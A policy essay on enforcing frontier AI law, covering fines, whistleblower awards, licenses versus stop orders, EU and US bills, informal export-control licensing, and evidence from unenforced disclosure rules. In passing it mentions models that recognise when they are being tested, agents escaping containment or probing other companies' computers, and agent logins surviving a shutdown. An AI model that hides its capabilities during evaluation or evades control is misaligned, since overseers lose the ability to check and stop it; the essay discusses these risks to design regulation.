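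The American laws and bills already protect some honest mistakes. SB 53 excuses a false statement that a developer made in good faith if it was reasonable at the time, and the July FRONTIER Act does the same for the report that accompanies a new model. An incident is not in itself a violation under either text, so a developer that reports one promptly often can't be fined. But it could still be fined if the report reveals that it broke its own framework. State attorneys general who receive incident reports could also sue for penalties, as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan notes. A developer's lawyers would therefore read every draft report as possible evidence against the company, and the bill's penalty clause does not reduce the penalty for developers that come forward.

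The fine for hiding a breach should also be at least as large as the fine for the breach itself. This is true of the EU's rules for models. Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can fine a developer just for refusing a request for information, with the same 3% maximum as for breaking a safety duty. Under the AI Act's rules for applications, however, the fine for hiding a breach can be smaller. According to Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement*, a company can be fined up to 3% of turnover for breaching many of those rules but only up to 1% for giving the authorities misleading information, so some companies would find it cheaper to mislead.

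Large fines can reduce concealment if the law shares them with employees who report violations. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of what it collects in cases above $1 million. Under an AI law with the same terms, a whistleblower would receive at least $150 million from a $1.5 billion fine but nothing from a $1 million fine. A $150 million award would make it very hard for a whole team to keep a violation secret.

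### Whether heavy penalties favor large companies

A fixed fine that barely affects a large company could drive a startup out of business. The hypothetical developer earns $1 million in 10 minutes, while a company with $5 million in yearly revenue needs more than two months to earn that much.

Sponsors of the FRONTIER Act answer that it covers only companies that spend heavily on AI, and Rep. Jay Obernolte's office praises the bill for letting smaller innovators build technology instead of dealing with red tape. The framework and audit requirements do apply only to heavy spenders. But any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations must report incidents and publish a report on each new model, or face the same maximum penalty as Google, $1 million a day. A company that can afford such a training run isn't tiny, but it may have no revenue.

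Scaling fines to turnover solves most of this, if lawmakers get the minimum right. The EU's maximum fine for model developers is 3% of annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the fixed amount applies to any company with turnover below €500 million. For a developer with turnover of €20 million, that is 75% of a year's turnover. The AI Act's rules for AI applications use the lower of the two amounts for small companies, which would be €600,000 for the same developer. Article 101, which covers model developers, has no such exception, so it is up to the Commission to keep each fine proportionate.

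As with the trigger, basing the maximum fine on revenue alone would exempt a well-funded laboratory with no sales. A better maximum would be a percentage of revenue or of yearly spending on AI, whichever is larger. At 3%, a laboratory that spent $4 billion a year on AI and had no sales would face a fine of up to $120 million.

### Starting small and escalating

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres, a law professor, and John Braithwaite, a criminologist, argued that regulators should match their response to how a company behaves. They pictured the sanctions as a pyramid. At the base, where most cases should end, officials persuade the company to comply. If it refuses, they send a warning, then impose a civil penalty, then a criminal one. At the top, they suspend the company's license and finally revoke it. When the company starts to cooperate, officials move back down.

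Ayres and Braithwaite thought that both a purely friendly and a purely punitive regulator would fail. Companies that care only about profit would exploit a friendly regulator, while a punitive one would make willing companies resentful, so that they do only what the law strictly requires. Persuasion works best when companies believe that the regulator would use its most severe sanction if necessary, though it rarely has to.

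American frontier AI law has few of these steps. California can negotiate or sue for up to $1 million, but it has no larger fine for a company that keeps refusing. The July FRONTIER Act has small fines and emergency orders, but little in between for a company that repeatedly breaks its framework without creating an imminent catastrophe. An official who has only a trivial sanction and a drastic one will often use neither. Congress could add fines that rise to several percent of revenue for repeated or deliberate breaches.

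Starting with a warning, as Ayres and Braithwaite propose, suits late documents and incomplete reports, where a first breach does little damage and the regulator will see how the company responds. It is much less suitable when a developer leaves its model's weights unprotected or switches off the monitoring of its agents. Ayres and Braithwaite's regulator learns whom to trust over many encounters, but even a first breach of this kind could be catastrophic. For these breaches, the law should skip the warning and start with a fine large enough to outweigh what the developer gains.

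## Powers to block a release or stop a training run

No fine will deter a developer that stands to gain enough from breaking the rules, so officials may need the power to stop the model itself. One form of this power is a license, which a developer must get from an official before releasing a model. The other is a stop order, where the developer can release the model without approval but must halt if an official tells it to.

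### Who must prove what

The United States uses both powers for other products. A drug maker must persuade the Food and Drug Administration that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it. A carmaker certifies its own cars and starts selling them, and the road safety regulator has to find a defect before it can order a recall.

The choice between licenses and stop orders matters most when a model's safety is uncertain. Testers can rarely prove that an AI model is safe, partly because some models recognize tests, and they can rarely prove that it is about to cause a disaster. This uncertainty keeps the model off the market if it needs a license, but leaves it on sale if the regulator has to issue a stop order. A staff shortage has a similar effect, since it delays safe models under licensing and leaves dangerous ones on sale under stop orders.

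Some proposals fall between the two. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a framework under which CAISI would have to evaluate each model before release. CAISI could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. The Institute points out that the requirement works only if CAISI can keep pace with every frontier release.

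The Hawley-Blumenthal bill of 2025 has a similar weakness. The Energy Department would have to set up an evaluation program within 90 days, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), and developers could not deploy an advanced model without taking part. But the bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that cooperated fully could still release a model that did badly. The bill's stated purpose, in U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), is to give Congress data for future oversight.

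### What wrong decisions cost

Suppose developers want to release 20 models, one of which is dangerous. A review catches a dangerous model 80% of the time and wrongly flags a safe one 10% of the time. On average, it will stop 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 dangerous models and delay 19 × 0.1 = 1.9 safe ones. About 70% of the models it flags are therefore safe, because safe models far outnumber dangerous ones. A model that passes still has about a 1% chance of being dangerous.

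Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm the dangerous model would do. Suppose each developer, like the hypothetical company in the discussion of fines, earns $20 million a day in profit from a new model, and a wrongly flagged model loses 30 days of sales. Each mistake then costs $600 million, and 1.9 mistakes cost $1.14 billion.

A license has a further cost, because every model has to wait for its review. If reviews take 10 days, the 20 models together lose $4 billion. A stop order avoids the wait, but officials act only after the release. Suppose their orders arrive in time to prevent half the harm. If H is the harm from one dangerous release, in billions of dollars, the net benefits are:

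License: 0.8H − 4 − 1.14

Stop order: 0.4H − 1.14

| Harm from one dangerous release | Net result of a license | Net result of a stop order |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | Loses $4.3 billion | Loses $0.7 billion |
| $5 billion | Loses $1.1 billion | Gains $0.9 billion |
| $100 billion | Gains $74.9 billion | Gains $38.9 billion |

With these numbers, neither power is worth having if the harm is below about $2.9 billion. A stop order is better between that and $10 billion, and a license is better above $10 billion. These thresholds depend on the assumptions. Profit is only a rough measure of the public's loss from a delay, since users lose something too, although many would use a rival's model in the meantime. But even with different numbers, licenses would still suit harms that are very large or happen too fast for an order to help.

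Most of the license's extra burden comes from the 10-day wait, which is a good argument for starting tests early. If evaluators did their work while the developer was still finishing the model, the wait would disappear and the license would be better than the stop order at any level of harm.

The size of the harm should also affect how strict the review is. Suppose officials could catch 95% of dangerous models by using a stricter test that also flagged 40% of safe ones. For every 20 models, they would stop another 0.15 dangerous models and delay another 5.7 safe ones, at an extra cost of $3.4 billion. The stricter test is worthwhile only if a dangerous release would do more than about $23 billion of harm. A regulator might reasonably use it to check for help with biological weapons and use the milder test to check for help with ordinary fraud.

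A review can be no more reliable than its tests. If dangerous models recognized that they were being tested as often as in the earlier example, the review would catch only 8% of them, and the license would be worth having only if the harm exceeded about $64 billion.

Because most flagged models are safe, developers need a quick second opinion. If a second team with the same error rates reviewed the flagged models, and officials blocked only those that both teams flagged, officials would wrongly block an average of 0.19 safe models instead of 1.9. They would also stop fewer dangerous ones, 0.64 instead of 0.8. The second team would probably repeat some of the first team's mistakes, so the drop in wrongful blocks would be smaller.

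### The European power to withdraw a model

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Developers don't need approval before they release a model in Europe, so this power works as a stop order. It has been in force since August 2, 2026, and it covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based, as Stan notes.

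The Commission can request a measure only if it considers it necessary and appropriate. It can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter. It can ask for specific safeguards only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. The developer can challenge a decision in the EU's courts.

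The Act calls all these measures requests, and the penalty for refusing one is a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. If the hypothetical developer earns a fifth of its $50 billion revenue in Europe, withdrawing its model would cost it about $27 million in sales a day. After 55 days, the lost sales would exceed the maximum fine of $1.5 billion. A company that compared only these amounts might keep selling and pay the fine, unless it expected the Commission to fine it again. But European businesses would probably hesitate to keep using a model that the Commission wanted withdrawn, so the request puts more pressure on the developer than the fine alone.

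### Licenses and emergency orders in Congress

Federal policymakers were discussing licenses well before 2026. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023. A Senate framework posted by Sen. Blumenthal's office that year proposed an independent body to license companies that developed models such as GPT-4. To get a license, a company would have needed programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. Federal officials later became more worried about overregulation, and the idea lost support.

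Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act revived the idea on December 3, 2026 (the date of the release published by Targeted News Service). The 2023 framework would have licensed companies, whereas Schiff's bill would require approval of each advanced model before release. Hashim and colleagues report that the bill relies on independent verification organizations for the assessments. The government would therefore approve or refuse a model largely on evidence from outside firms, so the earlier questions about who chooses and pays those firms matter even more here.

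**The SAFE AI draft**, which its sponsors released a day earlier, would let the Commerce Secretary block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous after the government's tests, and issue emergency stop orders. Rep. Sara Jacobs describes the emergency power as "targeted" and promises due process for developers. The emergency power would start long before most of the draft's other measures, so the Secretary could at first halt a model without the evaluators or safety standards meant to show when a halt is justified.

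**The July version of the FRONTIER Act** contains the most detailed procedure. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Rep. Lori Trahan defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident would have to involve the model helping with certain weapons, committing an attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

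The procedure has two stages:

1. The Secretary can issue a provisional order after a preliminary determination. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close. The order expires after 45 days.
2. A final order needs a written finding and expires after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only by making a fresh finding.

Every order must include the reasons for it, the restrictions and the conditions that would end them. The developer can ask for a fast hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then challenge it in a federal court in Washington. Congress receives a copy of each order. These are strong protections, and the expiry dates are especially useful because officials can't leave a temporary ban in place by doing nothing.

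The fine for defying an order is up to $10 million a day, only half the hypothetical developer's daily profit, so deterrence would have to come mostly from the threat of prison for willful violations. The Secretary might also hear of a danger too late. A private verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it within 72 hours, but only the very largest developers have to hire a verifier.

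Reps. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the **AI Kill Switch Act** on July 23, 2026. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. Developers would also have to report incidents and preserve the records that investigators need. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or a shutdown after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes this as a power for certain emergencies.

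Slowing a system is a useful middle step. If agents started probing other companies' computers, an official could limit how many ran at once or cut their internet access while customers kept using the model for writing. But the bill would conflict with the FRONTIER Act, whose July text allows federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the Commerce Secretary's orders. If Congress passed both bills unchanged, it could not expect Homeland Security's power to survive.

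In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a power to block unsafe releases and a right for companies to challenge those decisions in federal court. Stan reports that they hadn't settled how much power to grant and that the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. Sen. Bernie Sanders went much further that month with a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). To enforce a ban, officials would have to show that a model met the definition of superintelligence rather than that it was dangerous, which could be just as hard to prove.

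| Law or bill | Type of power | Who decides first | What that person or body must find |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Stop order | The European Commission | That the measure is necessary and appropriate |
| MONITOR Act | License | A federal regulator | That the model can be approved |
| SAFE AI draft | Power to block after testing, plus emergency orders | The Commerce Secretary | Unacceptable danger, or a serious and immediate one |
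| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version | Emergency orders | The Commerce Secretary | An imminent catastrophic risk |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Orders to slow or shut down | The Homeland Security Secretary | A system that can cause catastrophic harm |
| Anthropic's draft | Court order | A federal judge | An imminent catastrophic risk |

Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a blog post for corporate risk officers, argues that recent Californian and federal proposals assume somebody will recognize an approaching catastrophe but don't specify what evidence would justify using the powers. This is a fair criticism even of the FRONTIER Act. It is unclear whether a 1% chance of 1,000 deaths next month would count as a "material" and "impending" risk, and the first developer to receive an order would surely argue that it didn't. Congress or the regulator could list some events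 that would each be enough to justify an order, such as the theft of a dangerous model's weights or agents that keep escaping after the developer has tried to stop them.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's draft federal bill, which Politico published on October 16, 2026, would make it much harder to block a model than the FRONTIER Act does. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that the bill would limit government action to imminent catastrophic risks, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, with a threshold of 50 people. Critics said this let technology companies decide how many deaths were acceptable.

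Like the draft, the FRONTIER Act uses a threshold of 50 victims. Its test concerns harm that officials can foresee, so they would not have to wait for that many victims before acting. A better objection to both is that they could miss a steady series of smaller harms. The FRONTIER Act counts only harm from a single incident, so a model that contributed to ten deaths a month in separate incidents might never meet the threshold.

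The more serious difference is the role of the courts. Under Anthropic's draft, Hashim explains, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case, separate from any independent evaluator's findings. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a blocking order would hurt the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, objected that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm from not blocking the model. A judge could still weigh that harm, but the factors the draft requires the judge to consider favor the developer.

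A court can be too slow in an emergency. If criminals were using a model to do $100 million of damage a day and the case took 10 days, the delay would cost $1 billion. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could act on the first day and defend the decision afterward.

The draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, so Calvin shares Hashim's concern that it could make dangerous models harder to stop than they are now. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so officials would have no agreed standard to present to the judge.

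Hashim sees some improvements over the FRONTIER Act, including provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. Anthropic's interest in a strong role for judges is also understandable, because the Trump administration had already taken severe action against the company. Mowshowitz criticized Anthropic for worrying more about the government enforcing rules against it than about whether the government could enforce rules against everyone.

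Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints, but his reply didn't commit the company to changing the court procedure. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported the promised revision four days after the leak.

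As a compromise, Congress could let the Commerce Secretary halt a model for up to 14 days, the usual limit on restraining orders that federal judges issue without hearing the other side. Any longer halt would need a judge's approval, and the judge should have to weigh the harm of stopping a safe model against the harm of allowing a dangerous one.

### How Washington came to influence releases without a licensing law

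No federal statute requires developers to get approval before releasing a model, but the government gained considerable influence over releases in the summer of 2026.

The voluntary assessments followed Anthropic's announcement in April of Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability. President Trump's June 2 order setting up the assessments stated that it did not authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." Two days later, Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan also treated the arrangement as voluntary in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

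On June 12, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and the public lost access to both. Export law is meant to control what goes abroad, but it can also treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export. A company that sells access over the internet can't easily check every user's nationality, which may be why Americans lost access too. Lieu and Moran later wrote that the department had to use an export law "awkwardly" because it had no better tool.

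Four members of Congress from both parties, including Obernolte and Lieu, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to explain. According to the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, they asked about the department's legal authority and technical evaluations, how much evidence it had required, and how Anthropic could get access restored. They also asked whether other companies' models might be next, and requested an answer by June 26.

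That same day, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of releasing it to everyone. The company said that the government had requested the limited launch and that it had told the government who the partners were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the change publicly as "bad news." On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model broadly.

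In early August, the administration reportedly completed a framework for developers of the most capable models but did not publish it. The voluntary White House accord followed in September.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing, although none does alone. The Center is a liberal think tank and a frequent critic of Trump, but it accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It objects that the export controls served as a threat to every other developer, because a company that had seen what happened to Anthropic would find it hard to treat a request from the same government as optional.

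The administration says developers take part voluntarily. That is correct in a narrow legal sense, because no law forbade OpenAI to launch GPT-5.6 on June 26, and nobody can know what would have happened if it had refused. But a developer deciding whether to launch needs to consider what officials are likely to do as well as what the order says, and the Center's description fits that situation.

The informal system is worse than formal licensing in some respects. A licensing statute could specify which models need approval, what standard they must meet, how long officials have to decide and where developers can appeal. Outsiders cannot read the August framework to check whether it does any of this. Congress has also exempted most export control decisions from the usual rules on public comment and court review, although a company can still bring a constitutional claim.

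### Arbitrary and political decisions

Officials who can block models could use that power to reward friends and punish opponents. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election but refusing it to the Democrats. They could approve a model from a company in which the president's family had invested and hold back its competitor's. Or they could demand changes to a model's political answers in return for approval. These examples are hypothetical, but under a secret framework the public might never learn of such abuses.

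The administration's history with Anthropic gives grounds for this concern. The Defense Department had been trying since February to designate the company a "supply chain risk," and the two sides were in court over it when the Commerce Department restricted the company's models. The models' hacking ability may have justified the restrictions, but without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether the government acted for that reason or to retaliate.

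American courts faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when the government required a license to export encryption software, including over the internet. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued after officials told him he needed a license to publish his code. A federal appeals panel ruled in his favor in 1999, partly because the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules, so the question was never fully settled. A developer that wanted to publish a model's weights could make a similar argument, though a judge might see weights more as a working tool than as speech.

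Lawmakers can reduce the danger of abuse through the protections in the FRONTIER Act, such as written reasons, expiry dates and court review. The Center also wants Congress to be able to override a restriction. But the Act makes its emergency orders the exclusive route only for imminent catastrophic risk, so an official who preferred fewer safeguards could cite a different national security reason and use export law again. Congress should explicitly rule out using export law to restrict domestic releases.

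The Secretary can also favor a political ally by doing nothing. If the Secretary ignores a warning about the ally's model, there is no order for anyone to challenge. The law could require the Secretary to answer each referral from a verifier in writing within a few days and send the answer to Congress. The Secretary could still make a bad decision, but Congress would have a record of it.

### Foreign developers and published weights

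A government can fully control a release only if the developer, or something valuable it owns, is within the government's jurisdiction. The EU can keep an American or Chinese company from selling a model in Europe, but it can't stop the company from training the model or selling it elsewhere. How much pressure the EU can put on the company depends on how much the company earns in Europe. A developer with 2% of its sales there might leave the market instead of changing its model.

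The United States can stop its own developers from selling a model anywhere, but a Chinese laboratory that gives its weights away may have no American sales for officials to block. Officials could order American websites and cloud companies to stop hosting the weights. That would make the model less convenient to get, but people who already had a copy could keep using it and share it through foreign sites.

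A stop order comes too late once any developer has published a model's weights. In the example of the 20 models, stop orders prevented half the harm. With published weights they might prevent almost none, while a license could still prevent 80% on average. The case for requiring approval before release is therefore stronger for these models than for models that stay on the developer's servers. The risk of overreach is also greater, because wrongly blocking a release would deprive researchers and small companies of a model they could have used for free. Officials should have to show a substantial marginal risk before they block one.

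### Internal use and unfinished models

Requiring a license only for release leaves a company free to use an unreleased model internally. It could even lengthen internal use, since staff can keep working with the model while they wait for approval. A developer whose application failed could also keep running the dangerous model inside the company. The prototype behind most of the damage at Hugging Face would not have needed a release license.

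The letter from ARI and its allies asked the Senate to require more examination of models before internal and external deployment. The SAFE AI draft does this, and the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders also cover internal use. Requiring approval for every internal experiment would be unworkable because developers create many versions of a model and discard most of them. A law could instead require approval before a company gives a new frontier model broad access to the company's computer systems or uses it to automate research.

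A training run can be paused without losing any work, because developers regularly save copies of an unfinished model so that they can restart after a fault. If the run used 32,000 rented chips at $2 an hour each, leaving them idle would cost about $1.5 million a day, far less than the $20 million in daily profit that the hypothetical developer would lose by withdrawing a finished product. The company could also use the chips for other work. A longer pause would be more expensive if a rival kept training.

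The evidence is usually weaker during a training run, because an unfinished model has had fewer tests. An order to stop a run should therefore last only a short time and require a specific trigger, such as agents breaking out of their test environment or a score above an agreed danger level. It should also cover saved copies of the model, or the developer could obey the order and keep using yesterday's version. But researchers would need an exception to run the model under tight security so they can find out what went wrong.

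The order also has to work in practice. Agents may be running on several cloud services, with logins that remain valid after the main program stops. Bureau of AI asks whether anyone has tested the shutdown procedure, and the AI Kill Switch Act would at least require developers to have such a procedure. An inspector could check it in a yearly drill, timing each step as the company pauses a training run, stops its agents and cancels their logins.

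## What companies did when rules had no penalty or the penalty went unused

A fine or stop order deters nobody if officials never use it. Frontier AI laws are too new to have a long record, but researchers have measured how organizations behaved under two other disclosure laws whose fines officials rarely or never imposed. They have also checked whether companies kept AI pledges that carried no penalty.

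### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023 and covers software that scores or ranks job applicants. Employers that use this software must have an independent auditor check it every year for racial and gender bias. They must also post a summary of the results online and tell applicants about the software. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

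*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) measured what employers did in the law's first few months. For up to 30 minutes per employer, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices to applicants as a job seeker would. They found audits posted by 18 of the 391 employers and notices posted by 13. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

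The researchers couldn't say that any particular employer had broken the law, though their findings look like widespread lawbreaking. The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it override other conclusions. If two employers buy the same tool, the law covers one that gives the score 40% of the weight and two interviews 30% each, but not one that gives the score 30% and the interviews 35% each. Only the employers know the weights, and an employer that decides it isn't covered doesn't have to tell anyone.

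A missing audit can also mean that the employer doesn't use such a tool, hasn't heard of the law, is still looking for an auditor or has posted the report somewhere hard to find. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance." Among the employers with jobs in the city, the compliance rate could be from 5%, if the law covered all 267, to 100%, if it covered only the 14 that posted audits. When the team wrote to employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

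Some employers probably withheld bad results. The audits compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it passes 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio is 0.7, and American regulators treat anything below 0.8 as a warning sign. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the posted audits were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market scored below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

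The law gives employers a reason not to post their audits. It doesn't forbid biased tools, but a posted audit could help a rejected applicant sue under federal discrimination law. The most the city could fine an employer for one continuing violation is $547,500 a year. If the chance of a fine is 1%, not posting has an expected cost of about $5,500. If posting a bad audit adds even one percentage point to the chance of losing a $5 million lawsuit, posting has an expected cost of $50,000, so an employer that considers only money won't post it.

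New York State's comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, over the law's first two years and in December 2025 called it "ineffective." According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits, and 75% of their test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

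The department had chosen the 32 companies it reviewed from published lists of employers that had posted audits. An employer that posted nothing was therefore safer from this review than one that posted a flawed audit.

The department replied that it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the staff to do much beyond answering complaints. The lack of evidence isn't reassuring, because an office that relies on complaints and doesn't receive most of them won't collect much. The department accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but refused to set up a process for finding violations beyond complaints or to study why it received so few. Wright and colleagues thought the law gave the department no power to investigate proactively, while Timko and Schmidt, consultants who help employers with these audits, describe proactive enforcement as allowed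 but rarely used.

A law for frontier models would have the same weakness if developers could decide for themselves whether it covered them. A compute threshold is better than a phrase such as "extensive" internal use because two people with the same records should usually reach the same answer, but officials would still need those records. A law could require any company near the threshold to file a short statement explaining why it isn't covered, with a penalty for a false one. Failing to file would then be a breach that officials could prove.

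### Late results from clinical trials

A 2007 US law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results on the public register ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of completion. Coverage is much easier to check than in New York, because the register lists each trial and when it ended. The maximum fine is $10,000 a day, according to Clinical Leader's *FDA Nudges Sponsors To Disclose Clinical Trial Results* (2026).

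*Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) examined 4,209 trials whose results were legally due. Sponsors had reported results on time for 41% of them and eventually for 64%, which left more than 1,500 with none. Compliance hadn't improved since July 2018. The researchers thought a lack of enforcement was the likely reason.

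The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has become somewhat more active since then, but it still relies on letters. It first sends a preliminary notice and may follow it with a formal one. A sponsor risks a fine only if it fails to correct the problem within 30 days of the formal notice, so a sponsor that never receives one can be years late without risking a fine. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* counted 232 preliminary notices between 2013 and April 2026 and eight formal notices since 2021. In July 2026, the table of formal notices on the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page listed no fines in the eight cases.

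Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, a campaign group, petitioned the FDA to send at least 250 preliminary notices a year and to fine sponsors that ignored a formal notice, according to the agency's reply (FDA 2024). The agency refused to commit to fines, citing its discretion, but agreed to publish its preliminary notices, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

On March 30, 2026, the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, asking them to comply voluntarily for more than 3,000 trials. The agency has sent an average of about 18 preliminary notices a year since 2013. At that rate, it would need some 170 years to send one for each of those trials. In October, it sent two more noncompliance letters, to the drug companies Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

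FDA (2026) found that 29.6% of the trials very likely to be covered by the reporting rule had no results on the register. An earlier analysis by DeVito and colleagues found 36%. Reporting may have improved a little without any fines, but the comparison is rough because the two analyses selected trials differently.

The 2020 study also found large differences in compliance among sponsors that all faced the same unused fine. Companies' odds of complying were about three times those of sponsors such as universities and hospitals, and the odds for sponsors with many trials were about 12 times those for sponsors with few. Large drug companies have staff for such paperwork, and they have reason to stay on good terms with the FDA because they will need its approval for their next product. Frontier developers can also afford the staff, but no American statute yet requires them to seek approval for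 their next model, so they have less reason to please the office that receives their reports.

### The 2023 promises to the White House

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed a year later. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangers, protect unreleased weights and report publicly on what the models could do. The government set no penalty and created no way to monitor the companies.

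In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) did the monitoring themselves, dividing the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three questions about whether the company had cybersecurity measures for the weights, had a program to detect threats from its own staff, and limited access to people who needed it. Two researchers separately answered every question for each of the 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The whole team settled any disagreements.

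The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple came last with 13%. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven scored zero in that category, including Meta and Nvidia, and no company got full marks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor.

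A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept its promise. The company may still have kept it, because most of the commitments didn't require such evidence and companies have good reasons to keep some security details private. But a company can say that it has a program for detecting insider threats without explaining how the program works, as Anthropic did. The scores therefore measure openness as much as conduct, and probably underestimate how well some companies protected their weights.

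The scores overestimate compliance elsewhere. Companies scored highest on labeling AI-generated images and sound, averaging 92%, but those whose models produce neither passed automatically. The other eight averaged 84%. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for any reasonable step toward a vague goal, even when the company's other actions worked against it. Meta got its point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

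The two researchers doing the scoring initially disagreed on about a quarter of the answers, often because they couldn't tell from the wording what a promise required. The July 2023 commitments also applied only to models more powerful than any already on the market, so a company slightly behind the leaders could have argued that it had promised nothing about its current models. The September version instead covered models more powerful than the company's own best.

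Google later used such room for interpretation to decide for itself when a duty to disclose began, as the employers in New York had. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 without the usual safety documentation and published a first, short report about three weeks later. Google said it considered the release experimental.

### The frameworks promised in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more joined later. The companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

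Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published frameworks before the Seoul summit. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in early February 2025, as the deadline arrived. By March, METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks, all among the 20 signatories. The eight signatories not on its list included Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Elon Musk's xAI met the deadline only with a draft that applied to future models. It said it would publish a revised version within three months but took about six.

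Companies that had gone years without a framework published one in early February, within days of the deadline, which suggests that the deadline had some effect. But the companies could still change their frameworks afterward.

OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 to let it relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones. In May, Anthropic narrowed its security standard to exclude some threats from sophisticated insiders, about a week before it released the first model the standard applied to. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise not to train more capable models unless it already had adequate safeguards. Its leaders argued that it made little sense to hold back alone while competitors pressed ahead.

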